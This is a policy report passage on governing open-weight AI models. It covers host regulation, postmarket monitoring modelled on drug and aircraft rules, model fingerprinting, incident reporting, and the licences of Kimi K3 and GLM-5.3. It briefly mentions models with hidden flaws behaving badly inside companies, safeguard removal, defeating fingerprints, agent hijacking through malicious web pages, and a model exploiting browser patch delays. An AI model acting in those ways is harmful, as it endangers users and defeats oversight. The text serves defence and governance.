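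Many national AI projects already depend on open weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the two leading countries. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they build their models, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and four do both. More than half of these 40 would therefore have to change their plans if developers stopped publishing good weights.

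China's October draft made that possibility more serious. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS treats the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime support for open models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so. Shivam writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian companies using DeepSeek or Qwen now face uncertainty about future releases and commercial use.

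Open weights still give these countries more security than hosted access, because an Indian company could keep running its copy of Qwen even if China stopped all releases. But the copy would fall behind newer models, and the company would still need chips or a cloud provider to run it. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically.

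A licensing law for weights would add to these worries if only the richest countries could obtain or build the restricted models. A government that withholds weights for safety reasons could reduce the resentment by offering allies reliable hosted access, and by giving notice and following a stated procedure before it cuts anyone off.

### Regulating hosts and buyers

Governments can still regulate many of the companies that use open weights. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. Regulating these firms is practical for the largest models. Holding Kimi K3's weights in memory takes at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so most people use it through a host. The Manhattan Institute notes that American firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Together AI host Chinese open-weight models.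 A law could require all of them to screen requests for help with attacks and check the identity of customers who want advanced hacking tools.

In 2024 Congress barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Congress could similarly order American sites such as Hugging Face to remove a specified model. Like any takedown, this would mainly hinder casual users.

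These rules would miss the people most determined to cause harm. A criminal can use a host in another country, or rent bare servers and install the model without telling the cloud company what it is. Smaller models don't need a host. According to the Atlantic Council, more than 30 laptop models due in late 2026 can run models of about 120 billion parameters. The larger gpt-oss is roughly that size. R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether gating one provider controls a capability or only determines who can reach it easily. Gating hosts of open weights mostly determines who can reach it easily. That is still useful if casual attackers would do much of the harm, and it preserves most of the benefits for legitimate users.

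Rules for large buyers address the separate danger that a model contains a hidden flaw or behaves badly inside the company using it. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the House investigators that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the model's files. A government could require similar precautions from hospitals, banks and its own agencies, whatever country the model came from. These precautions would make those buyers safer but would not stop someone else from using the same weights to attack them.

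## Duties after the weights are published

Regulators expect some dangers to appear only after a product goes on sale, so they keep collecting evidence and retain the power to act on it. A developer that has published weights can do some of this too, but it depends much more on other people's cooperation.

### Drugs after approval

Most of the main trials behind US drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Rare or slow-developing harms may therefore appear only after many more people take the drug.

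Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed the 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that 32% had a safety event after approval, by early 2017. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label) and FDA safety announcements. The first event typically came about four years after approval. Only three products left the market for safety reasons, so most of the discoveries changed how doctors used drugs that remained available.

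Approving a drug on early evidence leaves even more to learn about it afterward. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way from 2011 to 2020. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them (69%). That count includes ordinary new warnings, which Downing's team left out, so the two studies' percentages are not comparable.

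The FDA learns about such problems mainly through reports. A company has 15 days to report a side effect that is both serious and unexpected, and for a drug with a new active ingredient it also sends summaries of other cases every quarter for three years and then every year (FDA). Patients and doctors can report directly. The FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting Compliance Program* requires only that a report include an identifiable patient, a suspect drug, an event and an identifiable reporter, so nobody has to show that the drug caused the event.

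FDA staff search the reports for patterns and publish a quarterly list of possible new risks. If a risk looks real, the agency can change the label, restrict how doctors use the drug, ask for more data, or suspend or end sales (FDA, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*). The agency also orders follow-up studies when it approves drugs. Of the 110 new drugs and biological products it approved from 2009 to 2012, 97 came with at least one compulsory study, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*.

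### Aircraft and modified crops

When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design are likely to share, it issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying the aircraft. Under *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* of the US federal regulations, anyone who ignores a directive commits a separate violation with each flight. A directive applies even if the owner has modified the part it covers.

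The FAA can ground an aircraft type within days. On 4 November 2025 an MD-11 cargo aircraft lost its left engine during take-off and crashed in Louisville, Kentucky. Four days later, before investigators had found the cause, the FAA sent all known US owners and operators of the type an emergency directive barring further flights until they had inspected and repaired their aircraft. The order affected 109 US-registered aircraft, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025). In April 2026 Louisville's congressman urged the agency to ground the MD-11 permanently (McGarvey, 2026).

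In the EU, a company that sells a genetically modified organism must follow a monitoring plan, which is part of the consent. It has to look for both the effects that the risk assessment predicted and unexpected ones. Bayer, for example, still files yearly reports on MON 810 maize (European Commission, *About monitoring plans and reports*). National governments can later ban a crop on policy grounds or restrict it because of a new risk (European Commission, *GMO authorisations for cultivation*).

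Consent lasts at most ten years, so the company must eventually justify the product again using what people have learned since. A proposal described by Applied Microbiology International would end this regular review for modified micro-organisms by removing the time limit. A time limit would have less effect on published weights, because the file would keep working after permission expired, although large hosts might stop offering the model.

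### Tracking copies and altered versions

The FAA could ground the MD-11 quickly because it knew who had one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had about 2.78 million downloads by early September 2026, according to Forkast, but Moonshot has no comparable list of who has the model. The number of users is also hard to infer from downloads, since one company may download a model many times and share a single copy among thousands of staff.

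The developer can still watch what people post publicly. At one point, Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantised versions, which have rounded weights and so need less memory. By 2 September, one set of quantised files from the company Unsloth had 74,544 downloads, compared with 94,403 for the original, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. A developer that monitored only its own page would have missed much of the early use.

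Public records get worse as people build on one another's models. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, audited 2.1 million model pages on Hugging Face. They started with 1,916 models whose licences restricted harmful uses and followed the models derived from them. The share still showing a restriction halved roughly every 1.3 steps, where a step is one round of fine-tuning, merging or other modification. Public information was enough to judge only 38% of the models one step from the original. The figure was sometimes above half at two to four steps, but 9% at seven.

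The audit examined licence restrictions, not whether the models were dangerous. It also covered only versions whose origin was public, so it could miss a version whose maker removed the safeguards and left the original model's name off the page to hide where it came from.

Hosting sites could fix part of this. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that copied each model's restrictions from its parent. They found that the rule needed almost complete enforcement to help, because some families of models had no stated licence to copy. A rule requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked with moderate enforcement.

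### Marks that trace a version to its source

A developer can train a fingerprint into a model, such as an unusual answer to a secret prompt, and this may survive in versions that others build from the model. The developer can also try to watermark the model's text by training the model to favour certain words in a pattern that software can detect. Even without either mark, investigators can sometimes identify an altered model by comparing its weights with those of known models. Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat these techniques with some effort.

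Everyone who downloads an open model gets the same file, so a fingerprint identifies the model but not the person who misused it. If police find a model on an attacker's server, they could still use the fingerprint to identify which release it came from, and the developer would learn what people are doing with its weights.

### Incident reports

Some users already report problems informally. Hugging Face's discussion page for GLM-5.3 has threads titled "Behavioral problems" and "Security issue: ZCode" mixed in with technical suggestions and a price comparison. A proper reporting form could adapt the FDA's minimum requirements, with fields for the exact model version, how the person ran it, what happened and how to contact them. As with drugs, the person reporting should not have to prove what caused the problem.

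This will work better for accidents than for misuse. A patient usually knows which drug they took, but a company hit by a cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used, and the attacker won't report it. Developers therefore need indirect evidence too. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of comparable hosted models and sharing warnings with other organisations. Z.ai, for instance, sells hosted access to the model it published, so a new kind of abuse among its customers would suggest what people may be doing with their own copies.

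Responsibility for harm from an altered version is also unsettled. Under EU rules, a company that significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk can become its provider and take on duties of its own. This helps when the company can be identified, but not when someone uploads the altered version anonymously.

### When a published model proves dangerous

The developer should first confirm the finding on the exact file it published, and add filters to its own hosted version or switch that version off. Then it can contact the other hosts, which for Kimi K3 included Baseten, Fireworks, Nebius, Together and DigitalOcean on the day the weights came out, according to Latent Space. If all the hosts agreed to block a dangerous use, most customers would quickly lose access to it, because few people can run a model that size themselves. But the hosts may refuse, and a developer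 that has never spoken to them may spend days finding the right person.

The developer can also ask Hugging Face and similar sites to remove the original and altered versions, but the request may draw attention to the danger and prompt people to save copies. The developer should tell defenders about the problem privately before the public learns of it, if they can use the extra time.

People have good reason to install a safer replacement when the flaw threatens them, for example if a malicious web page can take over an agent that runs on the model. But someone who keeps using the old file usually breaks no law, unlike an owner who flies a grounded aircraft. The developer can encourage legitimate users and hosts to switch by making the replacement better at ordinary work, but a more capable model brings its own risks and needs new tests.

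Defences outside the model are more dependable, because they also work against people who keep the old weights. Tse and colleagues say that if a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. For example, software makers could shorten the delay between publishing a security fix and delivering it to users. GLM-5.3 was able to exploit this delay in Firefox. Companies that make DNA to order could check more orders for dangerous sequences.

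### The licences of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

A licence is the only set of instructions a developer can attach to every official copy. Almost anyone may use, alter and sell both models under their licences, which set special terms for companies that offer "Model as a Service". A company does this when it gives others access to the model and lets them control its inputs, settings or training data.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
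|---|---|---|
| **Hosts that need consent** | Those with revenue above $20 million in any 12 months | Those with revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months |
| **What they must do** | Sign a separate agreement with Moonshot | Pass Z.ai's security review |
| **Uses outside this clause** | Internal use, finished products with the model built in, passing requests to another host, and use through certified partners | Finished products with the model built in, and passing requests to another host |
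| **Duty to report incidents, install updates or stop using the model** | None | None |

The revenue limits apply to all income of a company and its affiliates, not just income from the model. The full licence, on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, also requires very large products to display the model's name. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the $20 million limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

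That low limit could be useful for safety, because Moonshot has to sign a contract with most large hosts and could use it to require misuse reports, filters or the removal of a dangerous version. The public licence includes none of these requirements, and its terms suggest that the main purpose is revenue. Governments can also forbid their companies to sign the contract, which is easier than stopping a free download.

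Z.ai's clause looks more like a safety measure, but it covers few companies. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, quote its requirement that large hosts pass a review before any commercial use. The review's scope and method are to be "reasonably determined by Z.AI". They note that the licence does not define "affiliates", although Chinese law defines the term used in the Chinese text. A host near the size limit therefore can't be sure whether it needs a review or what it would have to show.

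The clause applies to large hosts such as Amazon and Microsoft, which already have large security teams, and exempts small hosts that may have none. An American company covered by the clause might also need an export licence to give Z.ai technical details for a review, because Z.ai is on the US Entity List. If the largest hosts decide not to offer GLM-5.3 for these reasons, customers can use smaller hosts that no one has reviewed. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with far more early downloads, has no such clause.

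Terms like these work against companies that can be traced and have something to lose, but not against criminals who ignore them. Z.ai could sue a large host that skipped its review, though courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, which could weaken a claim against someone who never agreed to the licence.

Licence terms also get lost among honest users. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that in 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers dropped restrictive terms by putting the result under a more permissive licence. A company may therefore break a model's licence without knowing that its software contains the model.

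A stronger licence could require every commercial host to name a safety contact, report serious incidents and stop serving a version within, say, 48 hours of a justified withdrawal notice. Some hosts would choose a model with fewer conditions. A developer confident in its tests may be unwilling to lose those hosts, but it can't impose these duties later on people who already have the weights under a looser licence.

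### What to have ready before publication

1. **Anything the model should not know.** The developer has to leave hazardous material out of the training data before it trains the model.
2. **A fingerprint, and a record of the exact files.** Without them, it will be harder to prove later which release an altered version came from.
3. **The final licence.** It should include any duties for hosts to report incidents and stop serving a withdrawn version.
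4. **Complete documentation.** *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, which analyses 500 model cards, argues that a release needs a model card, a policy on acceptable use and a licence that work together. All three should travel with the weights, because people may never return to the original page.
5. **A way to reach users.** Hugging Face can ask for contact details and still approve everyone automatically. This would give the developer at least a partial list of recipients to warn, which it can't reconstruct afterwards.
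6. **A place to report problems.** The address should be in the downloaded files, and someone should be responsible for reading the reports.
7. **Agreements with the main hosts.** These should name an emergency contact and say what each host will do if the model proves dangerous.
8. **Results from a worst-case test.** The developer can repeat the test later, but only an earlier result could have stopped the release.
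9. **Repairs by defenders.** The most urgent ones should reach users before attackers get the weights.
10. **A written response plan.** It should say which findings would lead to a warning or withdrawal, and who can order one without waiting for the sales team to agree.
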